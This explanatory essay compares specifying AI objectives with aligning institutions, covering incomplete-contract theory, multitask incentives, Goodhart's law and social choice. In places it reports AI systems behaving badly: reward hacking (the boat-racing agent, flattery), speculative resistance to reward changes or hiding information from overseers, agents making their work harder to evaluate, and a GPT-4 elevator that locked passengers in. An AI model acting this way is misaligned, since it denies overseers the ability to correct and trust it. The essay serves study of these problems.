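# Specifying AI objectives and aligning institutions: how the two problems relate

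## The two alignment problems

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. It resembles an older problem in economics and politics, getting companies, markets and public bodies to produce what society wants. How closely the two problems resemble each other depends on whose goals an AI system should serve, which many definitions of alignment leave open. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives two answers and illustrates them with two invented cases.

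Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias, but the program picks up correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and its hiring decisions are biased. Mark builds a model that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. The model does this, but Mark then finds out that it is also sharply increasing political polarisation, and he leaves it running.

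Ted's case is a failure of direct alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on others. The operator is the person or organisation that creates, runs and controls the system. Mark's case is a failure of social alignment, which requires a system to pursue goals consistent with those of society, which includes everyone the system affects.

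Korinek and Balwit also tell a version of Mark's story in which the polarisation dismays him. The feed and the harm are the same, but the case now counts as a direct failure because Mark gave the system a goal narrower than what he cared about. An outsider therefore cannot classify such failures by examining the software alone. They also have to know what the operator wanted and what he did when he found out, but a company with an embarrassing product has good reason to say it is dismayed.

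The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are good or bad effects on people who did not agree to them and who neither receive compensation nor pay for them. For example, a camera system that tracks passers-by imposes an externality on them. Social alignment requires someone to weigh these effects as society would, and an operator who looks only at his own results will not. It does not require operators to eliminate externalities. Two corporations that compete with better AI systems hurt each other badly, but most societies allow it because consumers gain. Similarly, an automated system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having.

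### Three steps of delegation

Both problems are problems of delegation. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. For example, a shareholder is a principal, and the manager who runs her company is her agent. Korinek and Balwit use "agent" for anything that can usefully be described as pursuing goals, including firms, governments and AI systems. A company can therefore be both the agent of its owners and the principal of its software.

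On their account, delegation to an AI system has three steps:

1. The principal identifies her goals.
2. She conveys them to the agent.
3. The agent turns the goals into actions.

Each step can fail on its own. The dismayed Mark failed at the first, since he had not realized that he cared about his users' politics as well as their attention. In the paper's example of the second, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. That example dates from May 2022, and a present-day assistant might well ask which Jon he meant, so this step has become easier for everyday requests. Ted's case illustrates the third step, implementation.

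Objective specification means stating what an AI system is to pursue, through a reward, training data or written rules. It belongs mainly to the second step. Korinek and Balwit say that "AI alignment" usually refers to this step, and sometimes to the first as well. They admit that the steps overlap. They class Ted's program as an implementation failure because nobody corrected the biased data. It could equally be classed as a failure to convey the goal, since Ted used the data to show the program what a good applicant looks like, and the data included a bias he never intended to convey. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals by observing her behaviour, merges the first two steps.

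The economics of delegation does not carry over to AI unchanged. In its standard models, the agent's goals are given, and the problem is how a principal who cannot see everything can still induce good work, for instance through the pay in a contract. AI developers must first decide which goals to build in. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is shallower than it looks, since parents and military leaders also try to instil goals, and programmers often have to work around systems they cannot rewrite. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the difference more weight. He argues that a human agent has his own interests, while an AI system has only the objective that people program into it, and that problems arise because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. Economists have a parallel theory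 of incomplete contracts. LaCroix adds that even a perfect objective would not be enough, because a principal who cannot check the agent's work, or cannot see how the agent arrived at it, may still get results she does not want.

### Social alignment and the missing principal

Social alignment has the same second and third steps as direct alignment, but the first step differs because there is no single principal whose goals one could identify.

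Korinek and Balwit make the point with an idealised benchmark. If society had a complete ranking of all the choices an AI system might face, and built and ran the system itself, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment. In practice, people disagree about social goals, and companies run most of the systems. An operator who cared about everyone's welfare as much as her own would also make the two problems coincide, but only while her idea of what society wants stayed accurate. Korinek and Balwit warn that she would become a dictator once that idea drifted.

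Much writing on AI alignment does not address this. Korinek and Balwit quote the researcher Paul Christiano, who defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. An AI that served an operator's harmful aims could meet this definition. They also quote others who speak of "our" values or of what "we" want without saying who "we" are. LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned only relative to some principal. He distinguishes the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system from the people it affects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people.

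When interests conflict in this way, engineering a system to serve its operator better does not resolve the conflict, so institutions have a role. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court or a market, that shapes what people and firms do. Institutional alignment means shaping these rules and incentives so that their results serve social goals. Korinek and Balwit list familiar tools: informal norms among developers, impact assessments, prohibitions, and taxes on harmful uses. Existing rules may not cover new capabilities. For example, mass surveillance once took so much labour that a law against it would have been unnecessary, but AI has removed that protection by greatly reducing the labour required.

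Society usually makes rules for the operator and relies on the operator to pass them on to the machine. This works only if the operator obeys and the machine does what the operator wants. Ted could obey every law against discrimination and still have a program that discriminates. When rules reach the machine this way, social alignment depends on direct alignment, and this dependence is the strongest link the paper draws between the two problems. Where either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit favour rules that apply to AI systems themselves. They note that a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate judgements of many loan officers.

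The paper is conceptual. Ted and Mark help to sort failures, and they are no guide to how often each kind occurs.

### How language models get their objectives

Ted and Mark each train a system for one task. A present-day language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gets its objectives from several sources. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it abilities but little direction. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, begins its account with this fine-tuning stage.

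Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the procedure. People rank outputs in pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, subtracting a penalty when the language model strays far from its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model only estimates what people like, and it can give a high score to a worthless output that is very different from anything they ranked. A later method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

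Other objectives start from a text. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, and those critiques become training material. This reduces the need for human labelling, but the result depends on how good the principles are. Large developers now also publish specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its specification as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI uses it in training, evaluation and governance, and has revised it since the first version in 2024.

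Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a counterpart that it calls a constitution. According to Azar's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The document also complicates the idea of one operator with one set of goals, because Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users. (Its "operators" are business customers, a narrower sense than Korinek and Balwit's.) People outside the conversation are not principals, though hard constraints such as the ban on help with bioweapons clearly serve them. A behaviour specification can therefore include social aims as well as the operator's own, but the developer chooses which social aims to include.

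Developers also reward completed tasks. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, for example against a known solution, and developers reward the model when the answer is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with a reliable check, developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. For open-ended work, developers write a list of quality criteria and have another language model judge the work on each one. They combine these judgements into a single score, so the training depends heavily on the judging model.

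### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these rewards is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as clicks are for satisfaction. LaCroix gives predictive policing, whose stated aim is to reduce crime, as an example of what can go wrong. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the model on past arrests, which reflect where police have been at least as much as where crime has occurred. The model's predictions send officers back to heavily policed districts, where they make more arrests. Those arrests are added to the data and appear to confirm the predictions.

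Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A call centre that pays staff per closed call, for example, will get more closed calls but also more customers who have to ring again. In machine learning the corresponding failure is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* lists it among the documented failures of training on human feedback, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that rewards for checked answers have also made it prominent.

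*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes the gap between what a developer intends and what a model learns to misspecification, where the developer writes down the wrong target, and estimation error, where the model imperfectly learns a target that may be right. Because of estimation error, training can produce an objective that nobody wrote, which qualifies LaCroix's remark that an AI system has only the objective people program into it. The paper also argues that optimising a flawed objective hard enough leads to loss of control, and that developers therefore need to limit optimisation. Unlike the existence of the gap, that conclusion requires the further premise that capable models will act to get around oversight.

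### Where the comparison came from

This worry predates current AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the purpose "which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production. He also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival.

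These are direct failures in Korinek and Balwit's sense, but Wiener described the cause more broadly. He expected bad results wherever two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. He saw a related difficulty in science, which moves so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of where it is going. He did not develop either idea into a theory of institutions.

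Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who had worked for many years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute to try to work on the connection between the two problems. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes the institute as a non-profit for work on AI and "transformations of capitalism". Its fundraising profile, *Ai Objectives Institute*, groups AI, markets and bureaucracies together as large-scale systems to turn to human benefit. In a forum comment, Eckersley wrote that some bad market outcomes look like missing components in the objective that markets optimise, but that this was not a reason to dismantle markets. He added that taxes, regulation and product labels can also fail through Goodhart's law, and he considered these failures deeply analogous to failures of AI safety.

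The analogy assumes that a market has an objective, which is open to dispute. In its later research plan, the AI Objectives Institute was more careful, writing that solutions found in technical systems "may generalize" to social ones, or the reverse. It had no plans for technical alignment research apart from its work on joining the two. This was a hope about methods, and the plan gives no example of one that had already transferred successfully.

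This history raises two questions. The first is how the problems differ, given that nobody can retrain a market the way a developer can retrain a model. The second is whether people should work on them together. Co-alignment is the attempt to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. Its advocates, including proponents of "full-stack alignment", argue that neither effort will succeed alone. The alternative is for engineers and institutional reformers to work separately on the problems they know.

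## Theory of incomplete objectives in machines and contracts

Economists worked out part of the theory of incomplete objectives while trying to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage. In the standard model of delegation, the agent has a single task. Performance pay makes him work harder but also exposes him to bad luck, and the best contract balances the two effects. This model predicts more performance pay than firms offer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that firms offer less because most jobs consist of several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them.

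They illustrate the problem with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both can be right, because paying people for one task also draws their attention away from the others.

### The multitask model

In the model, the agent chooses how much costly effort to put into each task. The principal benefits from all of his work but sees only imperfect measures of some of it. She pays a fixed sum plus a bonus rate for each measured result. The agent raises his effort on a task until a little more would cost him as much as it earns. Knowing this, the principal chooses the rates that maximize joint surplus, which is her benefit minus his cost of effort and minus an allowance for the risk he bears.

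Suppose a school can test basic skills but has no way to measure higher-order thinking. If the test is exact, or the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus rate for basic skills is:

α = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The number k is the effort that higher-order thinking loses for each extra unit that goes into basic skills. (Formally it is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the teacher's cost function.)

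When the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time, k is positive and the school should pay less than basic skills are worth. If the teaching lost is worth as much as the teaching gained, the best bonus is zero, even though pupils need basic skills and the test measures them perfectly. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. The case against bonuses therefore depends on how the tasks interact, which differs from job to job.

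Holmstrom and Milgrom also use home renovation as an extreme case. Contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without these qualities, and the builder does not care how he divides his attention, any bonus for punctuality moves all of his attention to punctuality. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

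The fixed fee works only under the assumption that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will follow the owner's wishes when he is indifferent. Most people at work probably fit this description to some degree, but it is much less clear that a machine does.

The paper also describes remedies other than weaker incentive pay. An employer can forbid competing activities, give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, or make the agent the owner of whatever he might neglect. In fast-food chains, for example, a franchisee owns the outlet's long-term returns and typically keeps at least 90 per cent of sales, while the salaried manager of an almost identical company-owned outlet usually has no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual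 sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. These facts fit the theory, but they come from earlier studies with other purposes.

### When leaving something out does unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a similar problem, asking when a machine that pursues an incomplete objective leaves a person worse off than she was at the start.

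Their model describes the world by a list of attributes. The person always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. Her reward function can include only some of them. The AI system changes the world step by step until its reward is as high as the resource limits allow. The reward function never changes, and the system has no other connection to what she wants.

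If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and not necessarily bad.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete reward will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unattainable or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, satisfy the first condition. The optimisation method makes no difference, because the proof requires only that it maximise the reward.

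In a small constructed example, a person's true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* and *b* share a budget of 100 and the reward counts only *a*. The logarithms give both diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less utility than the one before. At the start, 30 units are unused, and the system puts these into *a* before it takes anything from *b*.

| *a* (rewarded) | *b* (not rewarded) | Unused budget | True utility |
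|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 6.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Optimisation raises utility while there is slack. Once the slack is used up, each extra unit of *a* takes away a unit of *b*, and the reward keeps rising while utility falls. The person is worse off than at the start once *b* drops below about 11.3. The final step raises *a* by less than one per cent but lowers utility by two and a half times as much as the slack had added. As *b* approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

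Small changes to the example remove the disaster. If something prevents *b* from falling below 12, the system stops at *a* = 88 and *b* = 12, where utility is 6.96, slightly better than at the start. If true utility is *a* + *b*, the system can take everything from *b* without doing any harm, because each added unit of *a* replaces a lost unit of *b*. An incomplete objective therefore leads to catastrophe only if the omitted attribute is hard to replace and nothing else protects it.

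### One table, two readings

The rows could describe a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last and all trained on the same reward. Let *a* be the time people spend on a social media feed and *b* their well-being. A weak system finds the easy improvements, such as removing posts that nobody wants to see. Its developers see both the score and users' satisfaction rise, and may reasonably conclude that the reward is a good one. A stronger system has used up these improvements and can raise the score only by reducing users' well-being, so good results from weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones.

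Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar illustration with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the reward includes, users and the company, taken together, are eventually worse off than at the start. The numbers are invented, and the theorem assumes that the reward stays fixed, whereas real companies revise theirs.

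The table also describes an employee on a bonus. Her budget is 100 working hours, of which she spends *a* winning new customers and *b* looking after existing ones. If the bonus for new customers is small, she uses her 30 idle hours to win them, and the firm gains. Larger bonuses lead her to take hours away from existing customers, until their calls go almost entirely unanswered. The size of the bonus corresponds to capability in the AI systems. The mathematics is the same because in both cases an agent with a fixed budget maximises a function that omits part of what the principal values.

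The decline is gradual only if the employee cares somewhat about existing customers. If she were as indifferent as the builder in the renovation case, the smallest bonus would lead her to shift all her hours at once. Her employer can also simply cancel the bonus and ask her to divide her time equally. If she is willing to work 100 hours for a fixed wage, the firm then gets the best result in the table.

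Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, combine the two readings by applying the multitask model to reward models. In their version, an AI agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation and the principal's true values. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives that behaviour, and aspects of quality that the evaluation misses keep only 1 − λ of their proper weight. In the logarithmic example, if the evaluation gives *a* its true weight, λ = 0 produces the 50/50 split, λ = 8/9 produces 90/10 and λ = 0.99 produces about 99/1. Wang and Huang derive that the agent neglects unevaluated quality to some extent whenever λ is above zero. They explain flattery by language models in the same way, arguing that human raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, so the reward gives too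 much weight to pleasing people.

Developers have an advantage over employers because they can often inspect the reward model and calculate how strongly it responds to each aspect of quality. Wang and Huang therefore propose ranking the likely distortions before deployment. The ranking's accuracy depends on how well developers estimate what the principal values, which they have to do by asking people.

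Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and they assume that a fixed share of these pairs can each go wrong in a distinct way. Given their assumption that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that developers check falls towards zero. But their conclusion that reward hacking becomes steadily more severe does not follow. In their model, if the evaluation covered nothing, only the principal's own values would guide the agent, and effort would go exactly where she wanted it, by the same logic as under a fixed wage. Whether more tools make matters worse is therefore an empirical question, and Wang and Huang suggest testing it by giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality that nobody rewards. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents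 will start to make their own work harder to evaluate.

### Why nobody can write a complete objective

Omissions from an AI's objective can cause harm, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can write an objective that leaves nothing out, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield works in law and economics.

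A complete contract would state what each party owes the other in every situation that could arise. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 falls short of this, because it leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties cannot think of everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it well.

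Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers fail to foresee some situations, save on effort, and may plan to revise the reward later. They also leave out what no known technique can teach a system, much as the people drafting a contract leave out what a court cannot verify. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race. A more careful designer would have avoided that mistake, but in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view no amount of care would remove all such gaps. They conclude that researchers should treat a flawed reward as the normal case and look for the best incomplete reward.

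This raises the question of why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. The paper answers with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker with the same terms in her contract would walk around the vase, because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and customs determine what counts as wrong when the contract doesn't specify it, and both parties knew this when they signed.

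Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that giving a machine something equivalent requires two abilities. The machine must predict what a community would condemn in a given situation, whatever that community's norms are, and it must count predicted condemnation against an action. They consider building in a list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The right treatment of a vase changes if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and it may change again if the patients regard the vase as sacred.

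They distinguish this from learning individual preferences, since a norm is a lasting pattern in a group and cannot be reduced to its members' separate tastes. But a machine that learns a group's norms also learns the group's faults. Communities condemn some harmless behaviour, tolerate some harmful behaviour, and may have no settled view of something new. In Korinek and Balwit's example, there may have been no norm to learn when Mark's feed polarised its users.

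The paper reports no experiments and proves no theorems. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls it "mostly a conceptual framework" and develops a formal version in which the language model is the agent and the reward is its contract.

### Which contract remedies work on machines

Weak incentives can work for machines as they do in contracts, but only if something competes with the weakened reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a self-driving car whose designers can easily reward speed but can reward consideration for other drivers only unreliably. They suggest rewarding speed less than would otherwise be best, so that it does not outweigh the other reward. With a single reward, reducing it achieves nothing, because a system that earns one tenth as much for *a* still does best by spending the whole budget on *a*. An employee on a weak bonus still has her own habits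 and conscience to guide her, but a machine needs a substitute. One such substitute is the penalty that developers apply when a language model strays too far from its starting point, since a smaller reward has less influence against that penalty.

Retained control also carries over from contracts to AI. In a contract, whoever holds the decision rights decides what happens in situations the text doesn't cover. The counterpart for AI is the right to switch the system off or change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who uses this right by reviewing the world at regular intervals and rewarding whatever she currently needs most. In the logarithmic example, she would reward *a* at 20/50, since *a* is scarcer, and stop the system at 50/50.

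Their guarantee requires that the system not waste resources, that it change the world slowly compared with the reviews, and that it not interfere with them. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The overseer also has to know what is happening. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. An overseer who holds the off switch but cannot tell when to use it has only formal authority.

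Renegotiation is in one respect easier with machines, because developers can retrain a present-day model without its agreement. An employee can refuse new terms or demand payment for accepting them, and the old contract sets her bargaining position. In a part of their analysis they call speculative, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system able to plan around changes to its reward might resist those changes or hide information that would prompt them. One possible safeguard is to build systems that are uncertain about the true reward and therefore treat human corrections as useful information.

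Another remedy is to make the agent an owner, as a franchise does. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, this could mean rewarding it for the network's size, revenue and public reputation as well as for accurate labels. An offensive label would then lower its reward by harming the company. At best, though, this gives the system its operator's full objective. It improves what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, but harm to outsiders affects the reward only if it also harms the company.

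Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose forbidding the system to change anything the reward omits, a remedy with no close parallel in employment. If *b* has to stay at 50, the system raises *a* to 50 and stops at the best allocation. But designers would have to protect many things they have not managed to list.

Punishment transfers least well from contracts to machines. A model has no savings to pay damages with and no career to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that such external penalties seem hard to apply to AI. They hope instead to imitate guilt by building systems that incur a loss whenever they predict that people would judge their actions wrong. Courts can still punish the company that runs the system, but this prevents harm only if the company can make the system careful.

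### Can language models read the norms?

In 2018, AI systems that could infer a community's norms were a distant research goal. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text in which people describe, argue about and enforce their norms, and on some tests they now predict those norms very well.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the situations on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked language models to predict the average rating for each situation, and GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did. In a repeat with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better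 than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 per cent.

The comparison favours the models because the participants gave their own opinions while the models tried to guess the average. A person who honestly disagrees with the majority therefore counts as inaccurate. Still, a system would need to know the averages to avoid giving offence, and GPT-4.5 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in them. Some of its errors were large. For example, it rated reading in church 2.73, while the participants' average was 6.43. Different models also tended to make the same errors, so using one model to check another would miss some of them. The study covers everyday manners in one country, which differ greatly from the case of the sacred vase.

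Applying a norm is harder than predicting an average, especially when the norm is a written rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in for their own safety. It later read the same rules differently and released the couple, on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

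He and colleagues see the same weakness in Constitutional AI. A principle about minimising harm could cover only physical injury or include hurt feelings, and the model applying it may switch between these readings. Legal systems have similar trouble with vague rules, but they have precedent, appeals, agencies that issue detailed regulations and accepted principles of interpretation. He and colleagues found little of this in AI training. They tested two substitutes, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling a panel of interpreters which method of interpretation to use, on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each made the panel agree more often on whether a response complied, which is useful for training, although a panel can also agree on a bad reading.

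By 2026 a research field had developed around the legal half of the 2018 proposal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which Gillian Hadfield co-authored, surveys work on designing AI systems to follow the law, having them interpret rules as lawyers do, and using legal structures to address problems of trust and delegation. One option is for a system to obey the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to it. This requires deciding which country's law to use and how to handle concepts such as criminal intent that may not fit a machine. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgements that reasoning from past cases requires. They regard law as a minimum standard of behaviour, so custom and ethics would still have to supplement it.

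None of this work shows that a system gives norms the right weight when they conflict with its reward. A model may correctly predict that people would object to breaking a vase and still break it if its training rewarded only moving boxes. Developers could subtract predicted disapproval from the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, but the prediction would become another proxy objective, and it could be wrong. GPT-4.5, for example, rated running at a football game 7.77 out of 9 for appropriateness, while people gave it 4.55. A system that optimised hard against such a predictor would have an incentive to find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as appropriate.

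## Theory of how markets differ from machines with objectives

The mathematics of incomplete objectives applies to anything that maximises a fixed function. A training algorithm is designed to do this, and an employee on a bonus roughly does it too. People disagree about whether a market does. Eckersley argued that it does, in a forum discussion about the AI Objectives Institute.

### Does a market have an objective?

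Another forum user accused the institute of pushing a political agenda, and Eckersley denied this. He wanted people to take "an algorithmic approach" to the terms missing from a market's objective, and to ask in each case whether and how to add them. He thought left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start from different estimates of how often markets fail and how often officials make things worse. He expected both kinds of failure to happen at some rate, and said the institute wanted to reduce them.

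A commenter replied that a market, unlike an AI system, has no place in its "source code" where anyone could set an objective. It is just a group of people who trade voluntarily, each in their own interest, and bad outcomes come from the way those interests interact rather than from a designer specifying the wrong goal. For example, two shops may each stay open late only because the other does, although both would earn more if they both closed at six.

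Eckersley's description fits externalities well. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river leaves the damage out of their calculations, and a tax equal to the damage, called a Pigouvian tax, makes them account for it. But the objective that omits the damage is the factory's, and it is hard to identify a separate objective for the market as a whole.

The closest thing a market has to an objective comes from two theorems of welfare economics. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) relies on them to defend markets and democracy as institutions for a future with very capable AI. Under strong assumptions, which rule out externalities and monopolies, a competitive market reaches an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Trade can also reach any outcome of this kind, given a suitable starting distribution of wealth. The same people with the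 same tastes and technology will therefore end up with different goods depending on who owned what at the start. If the market has an objective, that objective gives rich people's wishes more weight than poor people's, and it changes whenever wealth changes hands.

Goldstein and Salib give another reason to doubt that a market maximises a known goal. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argue that people cannot state much of what they know about their own wants and reveal it only when they choose between products at given prices. Some of this knowledge may not exist until they choose. A shopper may not know what a quieter dishwasher is worth to her until she sees two for sale. A market is therefore partly a way to find out what people want, whereas a training algorithm takes its reward as given. Developers who train on human feedback also learn from choices, but their raters don't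 pay for the answers they prefer.

The commenter was right that nobody can edit a market's goal, but legislatures and courts can edit the property law, contracts, liability and taxes that trade depends on. New rules change what people gain from their actions, and people then choose their own responses, including some that lawmakers did not foresee. Eckersley's warning that regulation can fail through Goodhart's law therefore holds even if markets have no objective.

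A company is much closer to a machine with an objective than a market is, because managers set its targets and a board can replace the managers. If Mark's company rewarded his team for what users thought of the feed a month later instead of for engagement, the feed would change, though not exactly as planned, because the staff have their own goals. Competition also limits which goals a company can pursue. If it gives up a profitable but harmful product, it may lose customers to a rival that keeps selling one.

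### Who can change the goal, and how quickly

An AI developer can retrain a model and replace every copy it runs. A board can announce a new target but needs its staff to cooperate. A government that wants a different result from a market has to change rules or prices and wait for people to adjust.

Public bodies often take much longer to change than software does. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected cases from twelve countries in which people's use of AI appeared to cause a surge in demand for a public service. Governments redesigned the service in 13 cases, or 15 per cent, and all of these changes were small, such as a tool for checking case numbers. Larger redesigns require coordination between agencies and often new laws, so they can take years or decades. Curl, a law student at Harvard, describes a similar limit on legal work. AI can make the work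 cheaper, but judges still have to resolve disputes and lawyers still have to understand contracts, so going faster than they can would mean less oversight.

The ability to correct mistakes quickly helps only if someone knows that a correction is needed. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy is good at detecting that need because voters only have to notice that things are going badly, not know which policy is best. They can then remove the government without violence. An AI company gets a similar signal when customers leave. But someone whom a camera system tracks in the street was never a customer, so she cannot send that signal.

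Slow correction is also useful, as Goldstein and Salib explain using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a rich elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather share its wealth than risk losing everything. But the poor know that the threat of revolt will pass and that the elite can then break its promise, so they revolt anyway. Giving them the vote solves the problem because the elite cannot easily take it back, and later majorities can keep taxes high. The offer would not reassure the poor if a government could cancel voting rights as easily as a developer updates an AI model.

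### Whose goal counts

A developer who builds a system for one operator can ask her what she wants. Members of a society want different things, and the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that voting may fail to combine their wishes into a consistent ranking. Suppose three neighbours have to agree on a use for an empty plot:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | garden | playground | car park |
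| Ben | playground | car park | garden |
| Cleo | car park | garden | playground |

Two of the three prefer the garden to the playground, two prefer the playground to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the garden. Whichever one they build, a majority would prefer one of the other two.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent social ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, a rule that always follows the same person's preferences, meets all these conditions. Korinek and Balwit omit the conditions when they summarise the result as covering every method of combining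 preferences except dictatorship.

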